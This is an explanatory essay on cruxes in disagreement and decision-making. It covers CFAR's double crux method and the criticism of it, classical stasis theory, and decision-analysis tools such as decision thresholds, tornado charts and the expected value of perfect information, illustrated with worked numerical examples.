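# Cruxes: Finding the Claims That Would Change a Conclusion

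## What a crux is

A crux is a claim that a conclusion depends on. Someone who changed their mind about the claim would also change their conclusion, or at least shift it a good deal. People mostly use the word when they disagree and want to know what the disagreement depends on, but a person deciding alone has cruxes too. Forecasters and researchers who study language models have adapted the term for their own work.

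In the usual example, two people disagree about whether schools should require uniforms. She is in favour because she thinks uniforms reduce bullying, and he is against because he thinks they don't. She would drop her support if she came to believe that uniforms don't reduce bullying, and he would drop his opposition if he came to believe that they do. "Uniforms reduce bullying" is therefore a crux for each of them, and because they disagree about it, it is a double crux. In *Double Crux*, a chapter in the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (an organisation that teaches reasoning in workshops), Sabien writes that the two now agree that schools should have uniforms if they prevent bullying and should not if they don't. They still disagree about uniforms, but they agree on what would settle the matter, and researchers can study whether uniforms reduce bullying, which they can't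 do in the same way for whether schools should require them.

Definitions vary in strictness. In an earlier essay from the Center (CFAR), B is a crux for A only if learning that B is false would be enough to make you think A is false. In Sabien's chapter, B needs only "the potential to influence" either person's view. The difference matters for people with many reasons for a conclusion. CFAR's essay mentions someone with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are enough to support the conclusion. That person can lose any three without changing their mind, so under the strict definition no single reason is a crux, though any four together are. Under the loose definition all eight are cruxes, but so is nearly every consideration that bears on the subject. *Training Regime Day 9*, a lesson on the web forum LessWrong, falls between the two, requiring that the person change their view "substantially".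 That wording is probably the most usable, though it doesn't specify how much change is substantial.

On any of these definitions, a crux depends on a person's reasons, not just on the topic. In CFAR's version of the uniforms example, the supporter favors uniforms because they blur class distinctions, and someone with that reason may not care whether the bullying figures change.

Shared premises and disputed side points are easy to mistake for cruxes. Her case in the example depends on the premise that schools ought to prevent bullying, but both people accept it, so it can't be the source of their disagreement, and proving it would waste their time. They may also disagree, perhaps heatedly, about whether uniforms cost parents more than ordinary clothes, even though losing that point wouldn't change either person's mind on the main question. CFAR's essay describes the tedium of sitting through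 a ten-minute proof of a sub-point that could never have changed one's mind. Sabien adds that a debater who wants to win has a motive to hide the real crux among eleven supporting points and let the other side exhaust itself on the rest.

A crux also differs from the evidence for it. A study that counted bullying incidents before and after a school introduced uniforms is evidence about the crux, but she could dismiss the study as badly done and still believe, on other grounds, that uniforms help. The two overlap only when a belief depends on a single source. In *Training Regime Day 9*, one person thinks the sky is yellow because a historian named Carol wrote that it is, and another thinks it is blue because Carol wrote that it is blue. What Carol wrote is then a double crux, and they can look it up.

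### Four senses of the word

Writers on the subject use "crux" in at least four ways.

1. A claim that would reverse a belief. This is CFAR's strict sense, and the one in the uniforms example.
2. A claim that would reverse a choice. Here the test is whether the answer would carry someone past their decision threshold, the credence at which a different option becomes the best one.
3. A question expected to shift a credence. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts on AI which events would move their estimate of a distant risk, and scored each event by the size of the move and by how likely the event was.
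4. A sub-question on which separate lines of reasoning differ. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, have a language model answer the same question many times. Each complete answer, with its reasoning, is a rollout, and a crux is a sub-question on which the rollouts disagree and whose answer may have altered the conclusion.

The two senses of "crux" can pick out different claims in the same case. Reber and colleagues discuss a forecast of whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. Suppose every rollout contains the same assessment of the airline's cash. Reversing that assessment might well reverse the forecast, so the claim about cash is a crux for the belief. But it isn't a crux in Reber and colleagues' sense, because the rollouts don't differ on it. The weight to give a rival airline's recent bankruptcy is a crux in their sense if the rollouts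 vary on it.

A belief can also change without changing a choice. For example, a head teacher whose confidence in uniforms falls from 90% to 60% may still order them. An event that would completely overturn someone's estimate has almost no expected effect if they give it a one in ten thousand chance of happening, so McCaslin and colleagues would score it near zero.

### Credence and conditional probability

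The third sense uses two terms from probability. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A conditional probability is the probability they give to one claim supposing that another is true. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. When you learn that someone has been vaccinated, you halve your estimate that they are infected, and when you learn that they have also been exposed to the disease, you multiply the result by 3.5. An initial estimate of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

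One rule connects a person's present credence with the credences they might hold later. The present credence has to equal the average of the possible later ones, each weighted by the probability of the answer that would lead to it. With A for the conclusion and B for the crux:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The supporter of uniforms might be 60% confident that they reduce bullying. If they do, she is 90% confident that schools should require them, and if they don't, she is 15% confident. Her overall credence that schools should require uniforms should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. If her opponent shares both conditional credences but is only 20% confident that uniforms reduce bullying, his overall credence should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. The whole 30-point gap comes from their disagreement about bullying, which makes that claim a double crux in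 graded form. If a study settled it, both people would be 90% confident that schools should require uniforms, or both would be 15% confident.

The rule also exposes the common mistake of naming a crux and then saying that either answer would raise your confidence. Anyone who says this has at least one estimate wrong. If a "yes" would raise her confidence from 60% to 90%, a "no" has to lower it, and because she thinks "yes" is more likely, the fall must be larger than the rise (45 points against 30).

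### From stasis theory to double crux

Lawyers and their teachers looked for the point at issue long before probability theory existed. According to Nadeau's *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek* (1959), in the second century BC Hermagoras of Temnos set out the first formal scheme for finding it. A *stasis* is a standstill, the place where an assertion meets a denial. Hermagoras's four questions for finding it were, roughly, whether the thing happened (conjecture), what to call it (definition), how serious or justified it was (quality), and whether this court or procedure should deal with it at all (objection). His book is lost, but *A Modern Theory of Stasis* finds the theory in nearly all the important works on rhetoric up to the nineteenth century.

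*Stasis*, a dictionary entry from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, applies the scheme to a stolen moped. The accused may reply that he never touched it, that he borrowed it with permission, that he was only taking his grandmother to hospital, or that his accuser is a gang leader with no right to complain of theft. Fingerprints on the handlebars would refute the first reply but are irrelevant to the other three. Heath (1994) says in *The substructure of stasis-theory from Hermagoras to Hermogenes* that the classification is useful in practice because arguments that suit a question of fact may be irrelevant when the dispute is over whether the act was justified.

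In his *Institutes of Oratory*, Quintilian describes how he looked for the crux of his own cases in first-century Rome. He went through each side's arguments and set aside whatever both admitted, since the crux had to be something they disputed. In one example, a man accused of killing a couple admits it but cites a law that allows the killing of adulterers. The prosecutor admits that the law exists but denies that the two were adulterers, so the crux is whether they were. If the prosecutor had also granted the adultery but objected that an exile could not claim the benefit of that law, the crux would have been whether an exile could. Quintilian also conceded disputed points when he could establish his case without them, and the dispute about what uniforms cost can be set aside for the same reason.

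Cicero comes nearest to the modern definition in *De Inventione*, where he tests a reason by removing it. Orestes killed his mother and pleads that she had murdered his father. Cicero argues that without this reason, Orestes has no defence and the case has no dispute. But Cicero's prosecutor does not deny that she murdered the father. He answers that a son still had no right to kill her. Both sides therefore accept the reason that passes the removal test, and the judges have to decide whether it justified the killing. The rhetoricians had separate terms for the reason and for the point to decide, but they had trouble keeping the system consistent; Heath counts three incompatible versions in Cicero's works alone.

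An advocate in this tradition wanted to persuade a judge, and nobody expected him to change his own mind. CFAR instead asked what would change the disputants' own minds. Its instructors developed the idea in workshops, and Duncan Sabien had published an explanation of it by 2017. The resemblance to stasis theory may well be coincidence, since the further reading in Sabien's chapter includes a theorem about agreement and some social psychology, but no rhetoric.

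### Why not simply meet in the middle

Finding a crux takes work, and it is easier to respond to disagreement by moving your credence toward the other person's. Conciliationism is the philosophical view that you should do this when the other person is as well informed and as able as you. A good argument for it is that if two equally reliable thermometers give different readings, it would be odd to trust one of them just because it is yours.

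If the supporter (60%) and the opponent (30%) of uniforms split the difference, both would move to 45%. That may be the best they can do if they have to vote in five minutes. But neither has learned anything about bullying, and both know that, by their own reasoning, the right figure is 90% or 15%, depending on the answer. Conciliation also requires each to judge whether the other is an equal on the subject, which people in a dispute often will not grant. Looking for a crux does not depend on that judgement, and someone can still move toward the other person's view in the meantime.

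The theorem in Sabien's reading list gives a second reason. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current credences in an event (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on), those credences must be equal. Real people don't fully meet any of these conditions. Sabien draws the modest lesson that a lasting disagreement is a sign that one person has information the other lacks, or that the two are reasoning differently. Different priors would also produce a lasting disagreement. Asking for cruxes is a way to find out which of these explains it.

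Agreement on a number also doesn't show that two people have pooled what they know. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and each person sees a different one. Whatever they see, both will say the probability that the coins match is 50%. Their answers satisfy Aumann's theorem, but they could have known for certain whether the coins matched by telling each other what they saw.

### Disputes about words and about values

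Some disagreements vanish when the parties say what they mean. If she counts only blows and threats as bullying and he also counts leaving a child out, they may not disagree about the effects of uniforms. CFAR's essay counts this as a success. Vague wording can also hide a disagreement, which is harder to spot. Sabien repeats a story about Sherman Kent of the CIA, who found that analysts had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" for a report, though their interpretations of it ranged from 20% to 80%.

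People can agree on the facts and still dispute a word when the choice of word has consequences. In Cicero's example, a thief takes a sacred vessel from a private house. Everyone agrees on what the thief did, but they disagree about whether to call it theft or sacrilege. If the law punishes the two differently, the crux is how to read the law, and more facts about the act won't settle the dispute.

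Disagreements about values are a harder case. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Double Crux* objected that the uniforms example fails the essay's own requirement, a belief that there is an objective truth to find. The objection has force when applied to the word "should", but not when applied to the claim that uniforms reduce bullying, which is why a factual crux is worth having. But if a parent holds that pupils have a right to dress as they please, whatever the consequences, bullying is not a crux for him. Aumann's theorem doesn't help either, because it concerns credences about events, and people with identical credences can still want different things. One can still ask him what the right rests on and whether he applies it elsewhere, for instance to safety goggles in the chemistry room. His crux, if he has one, will be a moral claim that no study can test.

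Most people's values are less absolute than that, so facts can still decide the choice. Suppose she would accept uniforms if they cut bullying by at least 10%, and he would accept them only if they cut it by at least 50%. They weigh freedom differently and may always do so. But if a good study found a 5% fall, both would vote against uniforms, and if it found a 60% fall, both would vote for them. They would still disagree only if the result were between 10% and 50%, and then they would have to bargain.

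## Finding a shared crux in conversation

Two people who disagree can look for a double crux by following a short procedure. Sabien gives it in five steps, and CFAR's instructors have changed the details over the years. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Choose a disagreement. The two people may hold opposite views, or one may think a claim 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make the claim concrete by defining the terms and picking a specific case. Instead of discussing whether you should be more outgoing, for example, ask whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
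3. Have each person list their own cruxes. These are the claims that would change their own mind, not the ones they think should change the other person's.
4. Compare the lists and look for a claim that matters to both people and that they dispute.
5. Test each candidate by asking "If this were false, would you change your mind?" (or "If this were true", for the person who doubts it). Both people should spend some time imagining each answer, in case they notice a hesitation they hadn't mentioned.
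6. Repeat one level down. The double crux becomes the new disagreement, and the two people look for a crux beneath it until they reach something they can look up or measure.

The third step differs most from ordinary argument, in which each person guesses what the other's view depends on and attacks that. People know their own beliefs better than their opponents do, so it is quicker for them to say what would change their minds.

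Eli Tyre, who has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, breaks the fifth step into four questions in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. A facilitator (or one of the two people) asks the speaker, "Have I understood your point?" and then, "If it turned out to be false, would you change your mind?" The facilitator then asks the other person whether they believe the point, and whether they would change their mind if it turned out to be true. The point is a double crux if the answers are yes, yes, no and yes.

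The other answers are useful too. If the first person wouldn't change their mind if the point were false, it isn't a crux, and they should offer another reason. If the second person already believes the point, it is only a shared premise. If the second person disputes it but wouldn't change their mind if it were true, it is a crux for the first person only, and settling it could still change that person's mind. Each question can take fifteen minutes, because people seldom state their reasons in one sentence.

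### A worked example

Suppose Nadia and Tom own a bakery and disagree about whether to "do more at weekends". They first make the question concrete by asking whether to open from eight until one every Sunday, starting in March. Nadia thinks they should, and Tom disagrees. Tyre suggests starting with the person who wants to depart from the default, so Nadia goes first.

Nadia says, "The café across the road opens on Sundays, and we look lazy next to it." Tom checks that he has understood, then asks, "If the café closed on Sundays, would you still want to open?" "Yes," she says. "More than before, because we'd have the street to ourselves." So the café is not a crux, and Tom doesn't need to argue that nobody thinks they are lazy.

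"Then what would make you drop the idea?" Tom asks. "The street is full on Sunday mornings," Nadia says, "and I think most of those people never come in on a Saturday. If they turned out to be our Saturday customers, we'd be paying an extra day's wages to sell the same bread, and I'd drop it." Tom says, "I think they are our Saturday customers. People buy one loaf for the weekend." Nadia asks, "And if most of what we sold on Sunday went to new people?" "Then I'd open on Sundays," says Tom.

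This second candidate passes. They disagree about whether most Sunday sales would go to new customers, and each would switch sides if the other turned out to be right about this. They can now ask each other why they expect what they do. If Nadia's reason is that the Sunday market brings in people from other towns, they can ask people in the street which town they live in.

Nadia and Tom still disagree about opening on Sundays, but they have already succeeded by Sabien's standard because they agree on the if-then statements: they should open if most of the sales would be new, and stay shut if not. The method doesn't require them to agree on the conclusion.

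A reader of an earlier CFAR essay on the method raised a puzzle about this goal. If B implies A, and the falsehood of B implies the falsehood of A, then A and B are equivalent, so how can one explain the other? They are equivalent only given everything else the two people accept. Nadia and Tom agree about wages and the price of flour, so for them, whether to open depends on who would buy the bread. Finding this crux helps because they can find out who would buy the bread more easily than they can settle whether to open.

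Sometimes the crux is no easier to settle than the original question. A participant in one of Tyre's training sessions disagreed with a partner about whether advertising does more harm than good, and their double crux was how bad the harms are. It passed the test but nearly restated the disagreement. The participant thought afterwards that the pair should have collected several cruxes and chosen the most substantial.

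### The many-reasons objection

The main objection to the method is that a carefully considered belief seldom depends on any single claim. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, uses the existence of God as an example. If someone persuaded him that the argument from evil fails, he would expect to remain fairly sceptical, because he has other reasons for doubt. A believer persuaded that the argument succeeds might likewise keep their faith on other grounds. If single cruxes are rare, double cruxes must be rarer, since both people must have the same crux.

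Refuting one of a person's reasons can have little effect on their credence if they have several others. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, make this easy to calculate because independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose someone starts at even odds, which is a log-odds of 0, and has five independent considerations in favour of a claim, each worth 0.5. Any one of them alone would raise their credence from 0.50 to about 0.62. Together they add up to 2.5, which is odds of about 12 to 1 and a credence of about 0.92. If an opponent completely refutes one of the five, the total falls to 2.0 and the credence to about 0.88, a drop of about four percentage points.

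The two people's cruxes may also differ. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, was doing good research. Lewis expected that losing the bet would change his own view substantially. He saw no reason to expect the same if Shulman lost, because Shulman might have other reasons to view the institute favourably.

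Lewis goes further and argues that finding a crux should worry you. If experts on a subject base their views on many considerations, someone whose view depends on just one has probably given it too much weight. Two people who settle that one claim may then agree and become more confident while still giving it too much weight.

As an alternative, he describes how the best philosophers he knows discuss a disagreement. Each offers the considerations that most affect their credence. They start with those where they differ most and where someone might change their mind, and move to the next when the current one stops being productive. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties, may know that their moral theories are a double crux for euthanasia. They also know that neither will give up their theory in one conversation, so they discuss something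 less entrenched.

### How defenders reply

CFAR's instructors accepted much of this, including that people often fail to find a double crux and can make progress without one. They disagreed with Lewis mainly about how most people's beliefs are structured. One instructor argued that people are usually convinced suddenly by one thing, rather than by carefully weighing many reasons, and that they collect the other reasons afterwards, partly because a list of twenty is more impressive than a list of one.

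On this view, a single claim often provides 60–90% of the support for a conclusion. If one claim supplies 80% of the 2.5 log-odds, removing it leaves 0.5, and the credence falls from 0.92 to about 0.62. The person is much less confident but still leans the same way. At 60% the credence would fall to 0.73, and at 90% to 0.56. So the objection and the reply both depend on how much of a person's confidence rests on a single claim, which probably varies with the person and the subject.

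The arithmetic also assumes that the considerations are independent, and often they aren't. Someone may have many reasons for thinking that a dropped object accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If they learned that they were standing on the Moon, all of those reasons would become irrelevant at once. A CFAR instructor gives a more realistic example: a person accepts all the evidence about the damage from climate change but doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) will help. More evidence of damage would not help someone persuade this person, because the two already agree about the damage and disagree about whether it matters.

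Another reply is to bundle several reasons into one crux, as with the eight co-cruxes in CFAR's essay. Lewis answers that with many reasons there are too many possible bundles. In the five-consideration example, removing any three considerations would lower the credence to 0.73. That gives ten possible bundles, with no reason to single out one as the crux.

Defenders also say that the idea "degrades gracefully", because people who find no claim that would reverse their view can still look for the one that would move it most. That is sensible advice, but Lewis replies that "strong consideration" already describes such a claim without new jargon. He also proposes a test of whether the cruxes people name are only strong considerations. Under the strict definition, the conclusion can't be true unless the crux is, so nobody should be more confident of the conclusion than of the crux. Someone who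 is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad and only 60% sure that it would cause a recession can't have the recession as a strict crux. Lewis offered to bet that even people trained in the method would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases.

The most persuasive reply is that the method is mainly for certain kinds of disagreement. A CFAR staff member who signs as Dan lists six that suit it, which he calls the core use case, in contrast to disagreement in general. Most are practical, such as two co-founders disagreeing about what their startup should currently focus on. The title of *Doublecrux is for Building Products*, an essay in the LessWrong sequence *Keep your beliefs cruxy and your frames explicit*, makes the same point.

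Lewis's objection is strong for questions like whether God exists, but much weaker for the bakery. Nadia and Tom have the same goal and only two options, and they agree on much of what bears on the choice, so a fact about their customers can settle it for both of them. They also have to decide, which makes an hour looking for that fact worth spending. Two people discussing whether God exists don't have to decide anything, and centuries of argument have given both sides plenty of other reasons for their views.

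The method can be slow even for practical questions. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a serious conversation, and most of that time goes to dealing with defensiveness and working out what people mean, rather than finding cruxes. According to *Keep your beliefs cruxy and your frames explicit*, some disagreements take years. Noticing what would change your own mind is quicker and doesn't need the other person's cooperation.

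### When a stated crux is not real

People sometimes name a crux that their view doesn't depend on. An Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo connects this with the idea of a "true rejection", the objection that actually keeps someone from accepting a view. Critics often raise a different objection, and would still reject the view after hearing a full answer to it. You can usually tell because, when you answer the objection, the person immediately raises another and is as confident as before. You can find this out faster by asking a hypothetical question, as Tom did about the café, than by spending a week gathering evidence.

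People can be honest and still name the wrong crux. Sabien notes that two people may check a crux and find that one of them hasn't changed their mind, which suggests that this person had other reasons they hadn't noticed. A workshop student may also invent a crux to please an instructor they admire, and believe in it. A critic described this possibility, and a CFAR instructor agreed that it was plausible. It helps to ask again some weeks after the answer came in, when there is nobody to please.

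An audience can also have the opposite effect and make people unwilling to admit to a real crux. Tyre points out that saying "X would change my mind" in public can sound like an endorsement of X. A minister who says she would close a power station if it were unsafe may read the next day that she doubts its safety. She has good reason to avoid saying what would change her mind, so it is better to ask her in private.

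Sometimes a person can't imagine the claim being false. If someone who trusts vaccines is asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism, they may reply that vaccines don't cause autism. Someone convinced that vaccines do cause autism may respond to the opposite question in the same way. Both people have said whether the claim is true, when they were asked what would follow if it were false. If a person has never considered that possibility, their yes to the test is weak evidence that the claim is a crux.

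A refusal like this can also mean that the question combines two things. Tyre once asked someone whether they would want to undo the recent growth of activism around Black Lives Matter if its leaders were wrong about how to bring about change. The person kept avoiding the question. When they looked into why, they found that the person saw the protests partly as a strategy and partly as an expression of pain, and thought it would be wrong to silence people in pain even if the strategy was failing, so the leaders' mistake was not a crux by itself. Tyre had thought of the protests only as a strategy, and learned something from the answer. But this was an easy case, because the two knew and trusted each other and the other person was used to this kind of introspection.

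Hidden motives are harder to deal with. Suppose an engineer wants his company to use a design technique he invented because it would make him look good and get him promoted. He can't easily say so, so he offers cruxes about error rates and production costs instead. You might suspect a hidden motive if his factual claims keep failing but his view, which benefits him, never changes. The procedure can still help his colleagues find out which technique has the lower error rate, but it won't change what he wants. The company would have to change what it rewards to do that. Tom's grumbling about early mornings in the bakery is worth examining for the same reason.

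Two honest people may also have different aims, such as revenue next year and revenue in ten years. If they agree on every forecast and still disagree about the choice, that is a sign their aims differ. Once the procedure has revealed this, it is no longer useful, and they have to negotiate.

Finally, neither person may know enough about the subject. A reader of Sabien's chapter complained about people with no medical training who try to settle whether a surgeon is cutting correctly by searching their own beliefs for something testable. The reader thought they should be reading about surgery instead. Lewis similarly guesses that, surprisingly often, reading a book is better than talking to someone who disagrees with you.

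### Evidence that it works

The evidence that the method works is thin. Sabien's chapter says that it "has yet to receive formal study", and CFAR's case for it rests mostly on the experience of its own instructors and students. By 2017 CFAR had taught the method to several hundred people at workshops, or more than a thousand counting short courses at conferences, and its instructors said that most found it useful.

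Lewis thinks this testimony should persuade almost nobody, including CFAR. The instructors invented the technique and benefit if it looks good. Many of the students paid a lot to attend, and they may have enjoyed the company but credited the class. He compares their reports to those of satisfied alternative medicine patients. His criticism is harsh but basically right, because people would probably report much the same thing whether or not the technique worked.

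CFAR also published results from a short survey of 124 workshop participants, who had just tried the method in pairs for about twenty minutes. They rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 49% said they had found a double crux. The average rating was 8.08 among those who found one and 7.56 among the rest.

The difference is about half a point, and finding the crux may not have caused it, since a good conversation would make both a double crux and a high rating more likely. The form also asked how easily the pair had found an interesting disagreement. People who found one easily rated the conversation at 8.14, and people who had difficulty rated it at 7.08, a gap about twice as large as the one for finding a double crux. No comparison group talked for twenty minutes without the method, and no independent observer judged the conversations.

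Estimates of how often double cruxes exist vary widely. *Training Regime Day 9* reports that CFAR instructors said they had always found one when they looked, though it sometimes took more than five hours. Half the workshop participants reported finding one in twenty minutes. But in an online discussion, one instructor guessed that a belief has a single dominant crux about a third of the time, and agreed that two people have a genuine double crux in only about 5% of disagreements.

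Part of the gap must come from different standards, since a pair with five hours can keep rewording a claim until it fits, and a beginner may count any strong reason both people recognise as a double crux. The low figure is still awkward for the method, because one instructor wrote in 2017 that they would lean towards no longer investigating it if people could find double cruxes in only 10–25% of disagreements. The instructor who gave the 5% estimate said CFAR had come to emphasise the "spirit of double crux" instead, which means looking for your own cruxes, preferring claims you can check, and assuming the other person has reasons.

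That would fit the view, common among people who have tried the method, that its benefits come from the habits around it. Lewis agrees that the habits are good but says people can have them without the procedure. The instructors reply that the procedure is a way to teach the habits, because telling people to be curious and open-minded doesn't work very well, while giving them a crux to look for makes them behave that way. They add that it is unfair to compare a class lasting a few hours with the skills of professional philosophers.

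CFAR once tested this informally at a workshop. Two instructors taught half the group double crux, while a third talked with the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. When the participants later tried to resolve real disagreements, the double crux group did noticeably better. But only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into concrete observations or predictions, so the second step of the procedure, rather than the search for cruxes, may explain the difference.

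## Finding the claims on which a decision turns

A person making a choice alone has nobody else's cruxes to compare with their own, but they can still work out which claims the choice depends on. Decision analysis, a discipline that grew out of operations research after the Second World War, has a standard way to do it:

1. List the options.
2. List the uncertain claims and quantities that affect how well each option would turn out.
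3. Give each one a base value and a plausible range. McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, recommend a low value with a 10% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value with a 10% chance that it is higher.
4. Move each one from low to high while keeping the others at their base values, and mark those that change which option is best.

Analysts call this one-way sensitivity analysis. They usually draw the results as a tornado chart, which has a horizontal bar for each uncertainty, with the longest at the top. In McNamee and Celona's example, a diagnostics company can launch one of two new products or keep selling its existing ones. At the base values, these options are worth $27 million, $24 million and $13 million. The leading product's peak market share could range from 10% to 40%, which accounts for more than 60% of the uncertainty about that option's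 value. That share doesn't affect the other two options, so a low share could put the second product ahead.

McNamee and Celona find that three or four uncertainties usually account for 80–90% of the total, and that some uncertainties people had worried about turn out to matter little. But a bar's length shows only how far an option's value could move. Finding a crux also requires checking whether that move would change the choice.

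### The decision threshold

Suppose option A is worth 40 whatever happens. Option B is worth 100 if a claim C is true and 10 if it is false, and you think C has a 0.5 probability of being true. On average, B is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so B is the better choice.

The decision threshold is the credence at which the two options are worth the same. If p is your credence in C, B is worth 10 + 90p, which equals A's value of 40 when p is one third. B is the better choice above one third, and A is better below it.

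The same calculation can show whether a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, though doctors haven't adopted it widely. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula:

threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit / harm)

The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it harms a patient who doesn't. In the example, choosing B over A gains 60 if C is true and loses 30 if C is false, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 60/30), which is again one third.

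Thresholds also depend on values, as in the uniforms example. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If you minded the loss of 30 twice as much as the formula assumes, your threshold would rise to 0.5. With a credence of 0.5, you would then have no reason to prefer either option.

Thresholds can also show that the same option is best on everyone's figures, so a disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If one partner's credence in C is 0.4 and the other's is 0.9, both should still choose B. McNamee and Celona recommend plotting the best option against the probabilities for this reason.

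### What an answer is worth

A threshold shows which answers would change your choice, but not how much effort to put into finding the answer. To judge that, you need the value of information (VOI), measured here as the expected improvement in the decision, though researchers also measure it as reduced uncertainty. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for sampling problems, in which someone must decide whether more data would be worth its cost. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, examines how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid.

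The simplest version is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Imagine that someone who is never wrong offers to tell you whether C is true before you choose. There is a 50% chance that they will say yes, in which case you choose B and get 100. Otherwise you choose A and get 40. On average you would get 70. Without the answer you would choose B and get 55 on average, so the answer is worth 15. In general:

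EVPI = (average payoff if you choose after learning the answer) − (average payoff of the best choice now)

You can get the same figure by multiplying the probability that the answer changes your choice by the average gain when it does, here 0.5 × 30. McNamee and Celona do this for a company that plans to bid $500,000 against one rival. Knowing the rival's bid would change the plan only if that bid were $800,000, in which case the company could safely raise its own to $700,000 and make $200,000 more. The chance of this is 15%, so the information is worth $30,000. If no possible answer would change the decision, the information is worth nothing.

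The value of knowing C depends heavily on your present credence:

| Credence in C | Average payoff of B | Better option | Value of knowing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | A | 6 |
| 1/3 | 40 | Either | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | B | 15 |
| 0.9 | 91 | B | 3 |

Checking C is worth most at the threshold, where neither option looks better than the other. At a credence of 0.9, C is still a crux, because learning that it was false would make you switch to A. But you expect it to be true, so checking is worth at most 3.

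Real evidence is seldom perfect, so suppose a test of C is right 80% of the time, whether C is true or false. If the result is positive, your credence rises to 0.8 and B is worth 82. If it is negative, your credence falls to 0.2 and B is worth 28, so you switch to A and get 40. The two results are equally likely, so you would get 61 on average with the test, 6 more than without it. A perfect test would add 15, so being wrong one time in five removes more than half of the test's value.

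A less accurate test, right only 60% of the time, would have no value. A negative result would lower your credence to 0.4, which is still above the threshold, so you would choose B whatever the result. In this example, a test has to be right more than two thirds of the time to have any value. The same rule holds in medicine, where a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what happens to the patient, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

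Once you have found a crux, it is worth asking whether you can influence it as well as investigate it. Making C true would be worth up to 45 (100 instead of 55), three times as much as knowing whether it is true. In the bidding example, McNamee and Celona calculate that knowing the company's own production cost in advance is worth $20,000, while being able to keep it at its lowest plausible level is worth $130,000.

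These calculations assume that you care only about the average payoff. People who dislike risk need a different measure, commonly either the expected gain in utility or the most they would pay for the answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that these two measures can give opposite rankings when an organisation compares questions from different departments. In one example, the first department can do nothing or take an even bet to win or lose $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a bet with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For a range of moderate attitudes to risk, learning the outcome of the first bet brings the larger gain in utility, but the organisation should pay more to learn the outcome of the second. The most it would pay is usually the better measure because it is easier to compare with other costs.

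### Large uncertainties that change nothing

A second claim, D, is about the state of the economy. Both options pay 30 more if D is true and 30 less if it is false, and D is equally likely to be true or false. D makes a large difference to how much you will get. It is the only uncertainty about option A, and on a tornado chart for option B its bar would be 60 long, compared with 90 for C.

But knowing D would be worth nothing for this choice. If D is true, A pays 70 and B pays 85 on average. If it is false, they pay 10 and 25. B is ahead by 15 either way. (Someone whose dislike of risk depends on how rich they are might be an exception.)

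McNamee and Celona write that the largest uncertainties often move every option by about the same amount, and that these are usually macroeconomic. To avoid being misled, you can chart the difference between two options instead of the value of each. D then has no bar, and C's bar runs from 30 in A's favor to 60 in B's favor.

A claim can also change which option is best and still hardly matter, because the two options are almost equally good near the point where one overtakes the other. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticise the usual measures of sensitivity for considering only how likely the decision is to change, and not how much the change would gain, which is often little. They recommend the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) because it includes both.

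In a second article, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), Felli and Hazen test this on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, which gave patients an expected 108 extra weeks of life, adjusted for quality. The original analysts had used thresholds and judged the choice to be sensitive to five inputs, including the chance of dying in surgery. Felli and Hazen calculated that perfect information about any one of the five would add less than 1.2%, or about nine days. The most valuable input to learn about was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts hadn't flagged.

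Felli and Hazen had to choose their own probability distributions based on the ranges and comments in the original article, so their exact figures are uncertain. But they report that the usual methods typically overstate how sensitive a decision is to its inputs, which means those methods identify too many cruxes.

### Where one-at-a-time analysis fails

One-way analysis can miss claims that matter only together. Suppose option B now depends on two suppliers. B is worth 70 if at least one delivers and 20 if neither does, and A is still worth 40. If you start by assuming that both deliver and then let one fail at a time, B is still worth 70, so neither supplier would have a bar on the chart. But if both fail, A is the better choice.

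Calculating EVPI for one claim at a time has the same problem. Suppose each supplier has a 50% chance of delivering, independently of the other. B is then worth 57.5. If you learn that the first supplier will fail, B is still worth 45, so you would still choose it, and the same is true of the second. Knowing about either supplier alone is therefore worth nothing, but knowing about both is worth 5, because there is a one in four chance that both will fail, and knowing that would save you 20.

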